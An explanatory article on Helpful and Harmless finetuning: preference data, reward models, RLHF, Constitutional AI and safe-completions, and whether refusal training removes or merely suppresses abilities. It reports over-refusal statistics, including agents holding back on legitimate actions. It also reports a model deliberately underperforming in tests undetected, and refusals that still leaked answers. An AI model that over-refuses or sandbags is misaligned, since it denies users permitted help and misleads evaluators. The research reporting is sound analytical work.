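# Helpful and Harmless Finetuning: What It Changes in a Language Model and What It Leaves in Place

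## How Helpful and Harmless finetuning works, and what "removing an ability" means

Helpful and Harmless (HH) finetuning is a stage in building an AI assistant. Developers take a language model that can already write fluent text and train it further on judgements of which of two answers is more helpful and which is less harmful. These judgements come from people or, in later versions, from other AI models. The finished model answers questions, follows instructions and refuses many dangerous requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a detailed account of the method in 2022, and developers still use much of it to train today's chatbots.

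When a finetuned model declines to explain how to make a weapon, its refusal doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone or still there but unused. An unused ability can come back through an odd phrasing, later training, or a thief with a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), while the model would have to relearn a lost ability. Developers therefore need to know whether an ability is lost or unused to judge how dangerous a new model is.

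### From text predictor to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, and training raises the probability of the tokens that do come next in a huge collection of documents. Meta's Llama 3, for example, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to the mathematical tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). A model learns most of what it knows about chemistry, law or programming from this training.

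A base model has no particular tendency to help anyone. It is trained to produce likely continuations of text, and a likely continuation of a question can be an answer or more questions, because the internet contains many lists of questions.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), researchers at Anthropic set out to make a general-purpose text assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless". They began with simple techniques. The simplest was a prompt containing sample conversations in which an assistant behaves well, placed before the user's question so that the model would continue in the same manner. They then trained the model to produce the same probabilities without the prompt as it did with it, which they called context distillation. Neither technique uses human judgements of the model's answers. A base model can pass for an assistant with this little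 help, which hints that it already had much of the skill, though this isn't evidence about harmful abilities.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) started from the context-distilled model. They worked with seven sizes of model, from 13 million to 52 billion weights, and used the largest for nearly all of the data collection. The name omits honesty because they did not train for it separately. They told their workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers with web addresses that did not work.

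### Collecting the choices

The training data for HH finetuning records people's choices between pairs of answers. A crowdworker, someone paid online for small tasks, writes a message to the model and sees two possible answers. The worker picks one, the conversation continues from that answer, and the process repeats at the next turn. A typical conversation yields about four comparisons.

Bai and colleagues split this into two tasks. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for advice, information or help with a piece of writing, and chose the more helpful and honest answer. The other task was red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. Workers tried to get the model to help with something harmful, such as planning a bank robbery, or to use toxic language, and they chose the *more harmful* of the two answers. For training, the researchers reversed that choice and treated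 the less harmful answer as the better one.

The data came in three rounds.

| Round | Where the answers came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same model, with an early preference model selecting among several candidate answers, most often 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Models that had already gone through reinforcement learning, replaced roughly every week for about five weeks | 22,000 | None |

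That makes 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. All but 2,000 of the harmlessness comparisons come from the first round, so the models learned about harm almost entirely from answers by the least trained model in the project.

The researchers chose not to define "helpful" and "harmful" and let the workers use their own intuition. Early on, about 20 people produced about 80% of the data. The team selected workers for the quality and variety of their writing, without checking whether their choices agreed with anyone else's. When it did check, Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. "Helpful" and "harmless" in this data therefore reflect the tastes of a fairly small group of people, recorded with a good deal of noise.

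Bai and colleagues came to regret one effect of picking the worse answer in red-teaming conversations. Each conversation continued from the answer picked, so the helpfulness conversations got better as they went along and the red-teaming conversations got worse. Past the first turn, the data contained no examples of a really good reply to a harmful request. The team had hoped for a model it nicknamed a "hostage negotiator", which would explain what is wrong with the request and perhaps talk the person out of it. But the data mostly taught models what to avoid, which they could do by flatly refusing.

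### The preference model

Asking a person to judge every answer during training would be far too slow, so a preference model does it instead. This is a language model trained to read a conversation and give the latest answer a single score, higher for answers that people would prefer. Bai and colleagues first trained theirs on other comparisons as general preparation, then on the crowdworkers' choices.

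A formula connects the scores to the choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. One point of preference score is worth about 174 Elo points, the units used for chess ratings. Statisticians call the formula the Bradley-Terry model. Zeng and colleagues derive it by assuming that a judge perceives the worth of each answer with some random error and picks whichever looks better at that moment. If the errors have a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, the formula follows exactly.

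Training adjusts the preference model until its probabilities fit the recorded choices. Suppose a worker chose A but the preference model scores A one point below B. The model then gives the worker's choice a probability of only 27%, and the usual penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability, is 1.31. If training moves A to one point above B, the probability rises to 73% and the penalty falls to 0.31. Only the gap between the scores enters the calculation, so a score means nothing by itself, and adding ten to every score would change no prediction.

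The two kinds of data conflict because the most helpful reply to some requests, such as one for help robbing a bank, is also the most harmful. A preference model trained only on helpfulness does much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and one trained only on harmlessness also does much worse than chance at picking the more helpful answer. A preference model trained on both learned to favour help in ordinary conversations and polite refusal in dangerous ones. It chose the intended answer 86% of the time on a separate set of test questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with an average of 75% that Bai and colleagues cite for people.

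The preference model made only a few confident mistakes on that test. In each, it favoured a polished, thorough but subtly wrong answer over one that admitted ignorance. Its score reflects how an answer reads to a person, and doesn't directly measure whether the answer is true or what else the model that wrote it might know.

### Reinforcement learning on the preference score

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. Here the model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the preference model scores the finished answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Bai and colleagues repeated this cycle with 137,000 prompts from their first two rounds of data and another 369,000 that a language model generated after seeing about ten good human examples at a time. Nobody gives the model a correct answer, and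 its only feedback is a single score for each finished answer.

The number is not quite the raw preference score. The full reward is

total reward = preference score − λ × KL

where KL stands for the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. To compute it, one takes an answer that the trained model writes, compares the probability the trained model gives that answer with the probability the starting model gave it, and takes the logarithm of the ratio; KL is the average of that logarithm over many answers. If the two models behave identically, it is zero. The constant λ sets how much each unit of drift costs.

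Bai and colleagues set λ, the weight on the KL penalty, at only 0.001. KL typically stayed under 100 in their runs, so the penalty took less than 0.1 off the score, roughly the difference between a 50% and a 52.5% chance of winning a comparison. They suspected that they could have left the penalty out altogether, and it probably did little to keep their trained models close to the starting model.

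In the last phase of the project, the team collected new crowdworker comparisons using its best model, added them to the old ones, and trained a new preference model and then a new assistant on the combined data. It did this to get data on good answers, because a preference model trained mostly on mediocre answers becomes unreliable at high scores, and reinforcement learning pushes the assistant toward answers that score highly.

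Bai and colleagues ask whether this training teaches a model new skills or only narrows it to a part of what it could already do, a question they call "subtle, perhaps ill-defined". The same difficulty arises when we ask what training removes, and there a careful definition helps a good deal.

### How current assistants descend from the recipe

OpenAI's InstructGPT, from about the same time, also used human comparisons and reinforcement learning, though Bai and colleagues point out that it had no harmlessness training. Much of the shared design is still in use. Writing in October 2026, Zeng and colleagues describe the standard sequence as supervised finetuning, in which the model imitates good example answers, followed by training a preference model (also called a reward model) and then reinforcement learning against it. Many developers now use direct preference optimisation instead, which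 needs no separate preference model or reinforcement learning. It trains directly on the pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one than it was in the starting model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, prove that the two methods, which are often treated as interchangeable, match only if the starting model does not lean too heavily toward the rejected answers. If it does, the training loss can keep falling while the model still favours the rejected answer.

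The source of the judgements has also changed. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic had a model compare answers against a written list of principles, which replaced much of the human labelling for harm. Written rules are now used in training most leading assistants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes finetuning toward the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution. It also lists "preference selection" among the tasks crowdworkers still do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same month, describes reinforcement learning that trains the model to reason at length before it answers, which the company says lets it follow specific written policies. OpenAI also scores the model on whether its whole response is safe, so a partial, careful answer can pass where the older approach would have pushed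 the model to refuse.

Because of these changes, a result from 2022 may not hold for a model from 2026. But a base model still acquires its knowledge by predicting text, and a later stage still uses judgements of its answers to change which answers it gives.

### Capability and propensity

A model's capability is what it can do when someone makes it try, while its propensity is what it tends to do when someone asks in the ordinary way. HH finetuning is designed to change propensity, since it rewards some answers over others. Finding out whether it also reduces capability requires a separate measurement.

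It is hard to tell whether a model has an ability, because testers can observe only its performance. Elicitation means trying to bring out the best performance a model is capable of, for example by giving it clearer instructions, worked examples or access to tools, by keeping the best of many attempts, or sometimes by training it further. Each result is a lower bound on what the model can do. A model that solves a problem once under good conditions has the ability, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may not have found the right conditions.

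A product can perform much worse on a task than its underlying model can. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes two releases with the same weights. Fable 5, the public one, comes with classifiers, separate programs that watch for topics such as cybersecurity and, when they detect one, pass the conversation to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In tests of cyber skills, Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, without those classifiers, scores far ahead of Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development, which means turning a software flaw into a working attack. Someone who tested only Fable 5 would badly underestimate what the weights can do. Because the classifiers sit outside the model, this example shows that an ability can be blocked without being removed, but not how HH finetuning affects the weights.

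For training that does change the weights, the nearest equivalent is a comparison with a helpful-only model, which is trained to be useful but either never gets the harmlessness training or has it removed. Bai and colleagues trained such versions in 2022, and Anthropic still makes them. The September document mentions a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards and reports that outside testers examine models with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Anthropic would have much less reason to make these versions if it expected harmlessness training to delete dangerous abilities. The practice is evidence of what Anthropic's staff expect, but only measurements can show whether the abilities remain.

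### Suppressed and removed

Suppose a finetuned model no longer shows some ability, even under determined elicitation. We can't define removal as making the ability impossible to recover, because with enough training a capable model can learn almost anything, including things it never knew. Recovering the ability is therefore evidence that it was never removed only if we also consider how much training the recovery took.

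A better definition therefore compares the resources needed to restore the ability to the finetuned model with those needed to teach it, to the same standard, to a similar model that never had it. The resources might be measured in training examples, computing time or money, as long as the unit is the same for both.

A *suppressed* ability is one that the model no longer shows but can relearn with far less training than a model that never had it would need. If relearning takes about as much training as learning from nothing, the ability has been *removed*. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model with no background in a subject needs 100,000 examples to reach a passing mark. If the finetuned model needs only 200, finetuning suppressed the ability, and if it needs 90,000, finetuning removed it or nearly removed it. At 30,000, neither word fits well because some of the ability has probably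 gone and some is left, so it would be more accurate to report the ratio between the two numbers of examples.

The comparison model should match the finetuned model in size and general training and lack only the ability in question. The cleanest way to get one is data filtering, which means leaving the relevant material out of the initial training text, but this requires a second full training run. Researchers with smaller budgets use rougher substitutes. If the substitute is weaker overall, it will learn slowly for reasons unrelated to the missing ability, and the finetuned model will seem to have kept more of that ability than it did.

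The content of the restoring examples also matters. If they contain the answers to the test, the model may recover quickly just because it learned those answers from the examples. The result is informative when the examples leave out the knowledge being tested, because a model that then answers correctly must have had that knowledge already.

The definition also allows training to affect some parts of an ability and not others. A difficult chemistry task requires facts, the skill to combine them, and a tendency to attempt the task when asked. Training could weaken only this tendency, and the model would then appear to have lost the whole ability. A method meant to remove an ability, such as unlearning (training meant to make a finished model lose particular knowledge), has to weaken or remove the facts or the skill.

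### Four ways of testing

Research on the question uses four kinds of test. The most direct is to make ordinary requests and record what the model does. This measures propensity, so it is the right test for predicting how a product will behave with typical users. It is informative about capability only when the model complies and answers correctly.

Elicitation goes further by using better prompts, more attempts or a helpful-only version of the same model. If the model succeeds, it has the ability. Failures are harder to interpret, and have become more so as models have improved. OpenAI reports that in trials where it pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. The model was acting under instruction, so this does not mean that it hides its abilities in normal use. But even on a well-built test, evaluators can no longer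 assume that a model with a low score was trying.

Training the model further shows how much training is needed to restore an ability, so it gives the most direct evidence of whether the ability was suppressed or removed. But as already described, without a fair comparison model, we can't judge whether that amount is large or small.

The fourth approach is to examine the model's internals. A model computes millions of intermediate numbers while processing a request, and researchers can search them for traces of the relevant knowledge even when the model refuses to answer. But finding information inside a model does not show that the model can use it, and failing to find it may only mean that researchers looked for the wrong pattern.

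### Why a refusal does not settle the question

Two models could go through the same HH finetuning after one was pretrained on a great deal of virology and the other on none. If both respond to a request for help with a dangerous experiment with the same polite refusal, they get the same score, because the preference model scores only the text of an answer. Forgetting its virology would therefore not increase the first model's reward.

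Bai and colleagues write that a model can probably score well on red-teaming prompts by responding with something like "I can't answer that", which only requires it to learn to recognise harmful requests. They expected this to be easier to learn than helpfulness. Recognising that a request concerns explosives, for example, is a much smaller task than unlearning the chemistry of explosives, and it is enough to earn the full reward in training.

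So HH finetuning applies no direct pressure to erase the abilities needed to fulfil a refused request, but it might still erase some of them by accident. Training a network on one task can make it worse at another, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and an ability that the model never uses during finetuning could be lost this way. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work which found that larger models are much less prone to this. A large model is therefore unlikely to lose much ability by accident, though it could still lose a particular skill.

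Compliance does not prove ability either. A model with no harmlessness training may comply with a dangerous request but give instructions that would not work. Testers therefore have to record both whether the model attempted the task and whether the attempt was correct. If they count every refusal as a wrong answer, a model that has only become more cautious will appear less able.

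## Comparing how models answer before and after the training

To measure the effect of their training, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with two models at once and choose one of the two answers at each turn. They converted the win rates into separate Elo scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

Workers clearly preferred the finetuned models to the context-distilled model the project started from, and finetuning improved helpfulness and harmlessness scores far more than increasing model size did. The helpful-only models were "far easier to red-team", while the models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness were very helpful and much less harmful. When workers judged helpfulness alone, they liked the helpful-only models best, so the harmlessness training reduced helpfulness.

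Helpfulness training alone also made the models easier to misuse. A model trained to follow instructions follows harmful ones too, so harmlessness training has to suppress some harm that came from helpfulness training earlier in the same finetuning.

The choice of requests can affect which model looks more helpful. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose conversations with an ideal assistant and asked workers to compare the writers' replies with the models'. Workers preferred the HH model's replies to the writers' 56% of the time and the helpful-only model's replies 51% of the time, which reverses the order from the main helpfulness test. The researchers attributed the reversal to the writers' prompts, which differed from the workers' usual conversations and included many "softball questions".

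### The conflict between the two aims

The same conflict appears in the preference models. Bai and colleagues trained them on mixtures of 42,000 comparisons, ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. The worse-than-chance scores mentioned earlier come from the two extremes. A model that had learned nothing about harm would score about 50%, so a lower score means the model has learned a standard that favors the wrong response.

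The researchers also kept the data fixed and changed how much each kind counted in training:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

The loss is the penalty for predicting the workers' choices badly. λ is now the weight on harmlessness rather than on KL. Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model (13 million weights) but by only 1.5% in the largest (52 billion).

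Bai and colleagues suggest that a preference model may in effect classify the conversation first and then score the answer by the matching standard, and that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. Their conjecture concerns preference models rather than assistants, but if it is right, a large model can switch between the two standards, favouring refusal in dangerous conversations without losing anything it has learned about helping.

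Few other pairs of goals seem to conflict the way helpfulness and harmlessness do. For example, large preference models trained on a mix of HH data and comparisons of article summaries did as well on each as models trained on that kind of data alone.

### How the data rewarded evasion

Early in the project, many of the assistants gave the same exaggerated answers to every remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. This was partly because workers had picked the worse answers during red-teaming, so the data contained hardly any good replies to bad requests.

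Bai and colleagues saw the imbalance in the preference scores. During reinforcement learning, the assistant's answers to red-teaming prompts reached the top end of the scores in the harmlessness data, while its answers to ordinary requests stayed well within the usual range for helpfulness. The assistant therefore had much more to gain from learning to help than from refusing. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly corrected the imbalance.

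A side experiment supports the team's view that harmful requests are easy to recognise. The researchers built a detector from the numbers that a language model computes while processing a prompt, and gave it only ten harmful examples. When the detector compared a red-teaming prompt with an ordinary one, it correctly identified which was which about 94% of the time with the largest model and 86% with the smallest. The smallest model has only 13 million weights and contains very little information about explosives or poisons, so recognising a dangerous request evidently takes much less knowledge than fulfilling it.

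### An outside audit of the data

Other developers used Anthropic's publicly released HH data to train more than 200 models. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues read 4,200 of the conversations that the data marks as the less harmful choice, a tenth of the total. They found only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. In 43.7%, the preferred answer was itself harmful and was preferred only because the alternative was worse. The other 44.5% were harmless because the model wrote nonsense, repeated the question or didn't understand it. Only one person labelled each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain.

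That last group makes it harder to tell a lost ability from an unused one, because training on such examples rewards a model for seeming not to understand. When Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, an old OpenAI model, on the full HH data, the word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its outputs, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness data alone. Some of these outputs were apologies for not understanding the question. A tester who believed such an apology would record that the model lacked an ability, when it might only have learned a phrase.

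The team trained three small base models in this way, using direct preference optimisation. It chose old models so that any safety behaviour would come from the HH data, not earlier training. It then tested the models on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts designed to reveal over-refusal, which means refusing or evading harmless requests.

| Starting model | Safe prompts refused after helpfulness data only | Safe prompts refused after full HH data | Unsafe prompts refused after helpfulness data only | Unsafe prompts refused after full HH data |
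|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.10% | 33.74% | 0.08% | 61.24% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.08% | 16.00% | 1.40% | 44.24% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.13% | 25.95% | 0.98% | 62.54% |

The harmlessness data made the models refuse unsafe prompts much more often, but the models also began to refuse between a sixth and a third of the safe ones. The team detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the figures also count replies in which a model apologized for being confused.

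Some of the over-refusal was a reaction to particular words. Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness data than in the helpfulness data. GPT-2 Large trained on the full data refused 92% of safe prompts about discrimination that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 20% of those with the word "older". The researchers then removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms and trained the models again. Refusals of safe prompts fell in two of the three models and barely changed in Pythia.

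Chehbouni and colleagues argue that many researchers have mistaken a defect of this dataset for an unavoidable drawback of safety training. Of 100 influential papers that cite the original work, half mention the trade-off or an alignment tax (a loss of general ability caused by safety training). The audit shows that carelessly prepared data makes the trade-off worse, but the models it tested are tiny by current standards, and Bai and colleagues had found the trade-off sharpest in small models. The refusal rates in the table therefore probably overstate how often a large model trained on the same data would refuse.

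### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's earlier HH model often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022), Anthropic's researchers tried to fix this by training an assistant to decline harmful requests but always explain why. They kept human judgements of helpfulness and replaced all human judgements of harm with a model's, guided by 16 written principles.

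"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" gave red-teaming prompts to a helpful-only model, which usually answered them harmfully. The same model was then instructed to criticise its answer against one randomly chosen principle and rewrite it, for four rounds per prompt. Finally, a base model was finetuned on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

The resulting model wrote two answers to each of about 183,000 red-teaming prompts. A separate language model read each pair along with a principle and estimated the probability that each answer was better. The researchers trained a preference model on these judgements and on 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning as before.

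In the rewriting step, the helpful-only model's criticisms were often inaccurate, but its first rewrite almost always removed most of the harm. The model that was easiest to provoke could therefore write an acceptable reply when asked, even before any harmlessness training, but it didn't tend to do so without being asked.

Workers judged the new assistant less harmful than the earlier HH models at the same level of helpfulness, and Bai, Kadavath and colleagues found it "virtually never evasive". This result depends partly on the workers' instructions. Workers in the earlier project had chosen the less harmful answer, but now they were also told to prefer the more thoughtful answer when two were equally harmless. Under the new instructions, the gap in harmlessness between the helpful-only and HH models shrank, and the HH model's harmlessness score fell in the later stages of training.

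The researchers had also trained a model to predict how harmful a conversation was on a scale from 0 to 4, and they applied it to 256 answers to each of 64 red-teaming prompts. By that measure, the HH model grew steadily less harmful during training, while the helpful-only model grew more harmful. The HH model's harmlessness score probably fell because the model was becoming more evasive and workers now marked evasion down. The team had also changed its pool of workers, so the new instructions may not explain the whole difference from the earlier results. Still, a harmlessness score clearly depends on how judges feel about refusals as well as on how much harm an answer could do.

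Like earlier methods, the new method could cause problems when training went on too long. The assistant became harsh toward people who made harmful requests, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to red-teaming prompts.

### Judging the answer and not only the request

Before GPT-5, OpenAI's models were trained to either answer or refuse safety-related requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that this decision could depend on small differences in wording. It gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 model received a technical question about setting off fireworks in two wordings that asked for exactly the same information. The model answered the neutral version in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. The refusal can't have come from missing knowledge, because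 the model gave the information when asked neutrally. This is a single example, but it is about as direct as behavioural evidence of suppressed abilities can be.

Under the new method, which the company calls safe-completions, OpenAI trains the model to give as much help as its safety policy allows. Two reward models each score the finished answer between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

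In an example with invented scores, a complete answer to a dangerous question gets 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that declines the dangerous details, explains the risk and suggests a legitimate alternative might get 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The older training would have given the flat refusal full marks, so a more helpful reply could not have earned a higher reward.

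Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in this part of the training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. The version with the new training was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on the rest. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. A flat refusal gets the lowest mark on that scale and a refusal with good alternatives gets a much higher one, so the scale measures how well the model does what the new training was designed to teach.

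As a more independent check, human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policies compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old version's. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of pairs and the old one more helpful in 30%.

The released models differed in the same direction. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones, though the two models also differ in size, data and general ability. Among unsafe answers to prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

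Safe-completions changed what counts as a good answer. It added no pressure to remove knowledge from the model, because the two reward models, like the older preference model, receive only the prompt and the final answer.

### Over-refusal in 2026

Over-refusal is still common in biology. *RefusalBench* (May 2026) tested a panel of frontier models on research prompts at several levels of risk. The models refused 30.2% of the time and gave only partial help another 15.8% of the time. Three models refused more than half of the lowest-risk prompts, which were written to be legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these prompts and 51.9% of the borderline ones, which suggests that its refusals don't track the level of risk.

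Some developers report far lower figures in other fields. In model reports on its *Transparency Hub*, Anthropic (2026) describes testing its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 on 300 legitimate and 300 harmful requests about elections. The model refused 0.33% of the legitimate requests and responded safely to every harmful one. Anthropic designed this test, and an outside test might give less favorable results. In a test of coding requests about computer security, Haiku 5.5 helped with 98.9% of the permitted tasks, up from 88.7% for Haiku 4.5, and refused 84.3% of the harmful ones, up from 66.6%. A fixed trade-off would not have allowed both rates to improve, but a model can gain on both if it gets better at distinguishing the two kinds of request.

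The biology figures also may not come from finetuning alone. Anthropic runs some of its models with filters that also restrict biology research that could be used for good or harm, so a test of the finished product may count a filter's block as the model's refusal. The rates can change without notice too. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark with 398 biology prompts that a model should refuse and 144 that it should answer, re-tested four frontier models in July with the same prompts and grading to measure how much their behaviour had changed since May.

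Models that carry out tasks as agents can also be too cautious, holding back from actions they should take. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether a model goes ahead with an action or holds back. Across 30 combinations of model and settings, models held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. Excessive caution is probably rarer in everyday work, because nearly half of the benchmark's 106 cases were designed to catch it.

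### Averages, worst cases and abilities

All these percentages are averages over requests that somebody chose, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they "essentially focused on the average-case behavior" of their models. A low average can conceal a serious risk. If a model complies with 1% of harmful requests, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers do better because they keep the wordings that work. Even in non-adversarial testing, the HH model was more likely to write something offensive when asked to imitate a particular style.

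Bai and colleagues also worried that their training might align models only "on the surface". Their finetuned models wrote more positively about every racial and religious group tested, but their gender biases remained close to those of the underlying language models.

These comparisons are even less informative about dangerous abilities, because crowdworkers judged how harmful an answer looked, not whether it would work. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues print one answer that recommends an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi, and they note that the advice is fabricated. A worker would rightly mark the answer as harmful, but it is no evidence that the model could break into a network. If harmlessness training replaced the answer with a refusal, the harmfulness score would improve even though the model never had that skill.

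## Ability tests on versions with and without the training

To find out whether training made a model lose an ability, researchers give the same test to two versions of the model and compare the scores. The meaning of a difference depends on which versions they choose. Comparing a model before and after all of its helpful and harmless finetuning measures the combined effect of learning to help and learning to refuse. Comparing a fully trained model with a helpful-only version comes closer to isolating the effect of the harmlessness training.

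Refusals, as well as lack of ability, can lower a score. Tests of general ability provoke few refusals, so they are easier to interpret than tests of dangerous ability.

### General ability

Bai and colleagues gave their models seven standard tests covering school science, common sense, trivia, predicting the last word of a passage, and exam questions from many subjects. They ran the tests both zero-shot, with only the question in the prompt, and few-shot, with several solved examples before the question.

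After finetuning, the small models did much worse on a wide range of tests, a loss called an "alignment tax". The models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights improved on zero-shot tests and did about as well as before on few-shot tests. The researchers give "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises the abilities of large models.

TriviaQA was the one test on which the large finetuned models did not beat their base models. It mostly measures recall of facts, so a small loss of knowledge would be most likely to show there. But it also calls for short, exact answers, so an assistant trained to be chatty could lose marks on wording alone.

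Solved examples show a base model what kind of answer the test requires. A finetuned model has already learned to answer questions, which would explain why finetuning improved the large models' results only when no examples were given. If so, HH finetuning made existing abilities easier to use and added little to them.

The coding results fit this reading. The team gave HH finetuning on ordinary conversations to models it had already trained on Python code, then tested them on short programming problems. The largest model improved, presumably because it had become better at following instructions. But with a good prompt, the coding model without HH finetuning did slightly better still. The prompt can't have taught the model to program, so the skill that finetuning brought out was probably there already.

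It is less clear whether the small models lost abilities or only became worse at showing them. Nobody measured how much training would have restored their scores. Bai and colleagues warn that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

Size may not fully protect a model, however. InstructGPT used models with more than 52 billion weights, and OpenAI still mixed some of the original text-prediction training into the reinforcement learning to stop test scores from falling. Whether a large model's scores fall therefore seems to depend on how developers run the finetuning as well as on the model's size.

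### The alignment tax in newer models

Some of the apparent alignment tax in recent models is over-refusal. LatchBio, a biology software company, reports that when models become more cautious, they often refuse harmless tasks, such as reasoning about how a drug affects the body or designing a cancer vaccine. A benchmark that counts those refusals as errors will show a drop in biological ability.

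LatchBio found no such drop in Grok 4.6, a model from Elon Musk's AI business. The model's new biology safeguards caused no mistaken refusals and did not lower its performance on any other benchmark in the company's suite. LatchBio attributes this largely to the model's ability to reason about what a user is trying to do.

OpenAI describes a similar improvement in GPT-6 Astra, which also reasons before it answers. Compared with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, it handles harmful requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. Good reasoning therefore seems to reduce the part of the tax that comes from misjudging requests.

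Neither result rules out the possibility that safety training weakens reasoning itself. Both compare a new release with older ones, and LatchBio notes that this version of Grok is much more capable than those it had tested before. If safety training had lowered the model's score on hard problems by a few points, general progress between releases could easily have hidden the drop. Measuring that drop would require two versions of one reasoning model that differ only in their safety training.

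### How refusals distort a score

On tests of dangerous ability, refusals are common enough to make a score meaningless. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and gets 7 of the other 10 right. If testers count refusals as errors, it scores 7%. If they leave refusals out, it scores 70%, which is its "refusal-corrected" score:

refusal-corrected score = correct answers / (all questions − refused questions)

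The model might know the answers to all 90 refused questions or none, so its true ability could be anywhere from 7% to 97%.

SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, ran into this problem when it examined GPT-5.5 before release in April 2026. On a test about especially dangerous human pathogens, GPT-5.5 answered nearly every question and scored 64.7%. Two models had higher refusal-corrected scores, but Claude Opus 4 had refused over 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 had refused 35%. These figures therefore can't establish which of the three has the most knowledge of pathogens.

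GPT-5.5 was also inconsistent about what it refused. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, it refused none of the 322 questions in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test and scored 52.0%, higher than any of the human experts who took the test. But when SecureBio asked it to carry out the steps of a protein design project that could be used for good or harm, it refused most of the steps so often that the testers could conclude little from the rest.

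Some of the model's refusals contained the answer. It would decline, propose a safer "alternative" task, and then give suggestions that also solved the original one. On one task it declined in every run and still earned marks. In another test it wholly or partly refused 23% of the time, but usually submitted a partly correct answer anyway. It could not have done this if it had lost the skill. Testers who discard every answer containing a refusal will therefore miss some of what a model can do.

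### What developers publish

Helpful-only versions avoid most of this difficulty because they rarely refuse. For its February 2026 system card on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several helpful-only versions for dangerous abilities. It also tested several fully trained versions from different points in training and the version it planned to release.

Some versions did better on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests, and others did better on tests of hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic counted every version's scores toward its final assessment, and many of the dangerous-ability results in the document come from whichever version scored highest.

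Reporting only the best score among several versions of a model is sensible for judging danger, since a success by any version shows what models of this kind can do. It is much less useful for measuring what harmlessness training does, because that requires scores with and without the training, and the reader generally gets only one score. Picking the best score also exaggerates ability a little. If six equally able versions each take a test with a random error of about two points, the best score will on average be about two and a half points too high.

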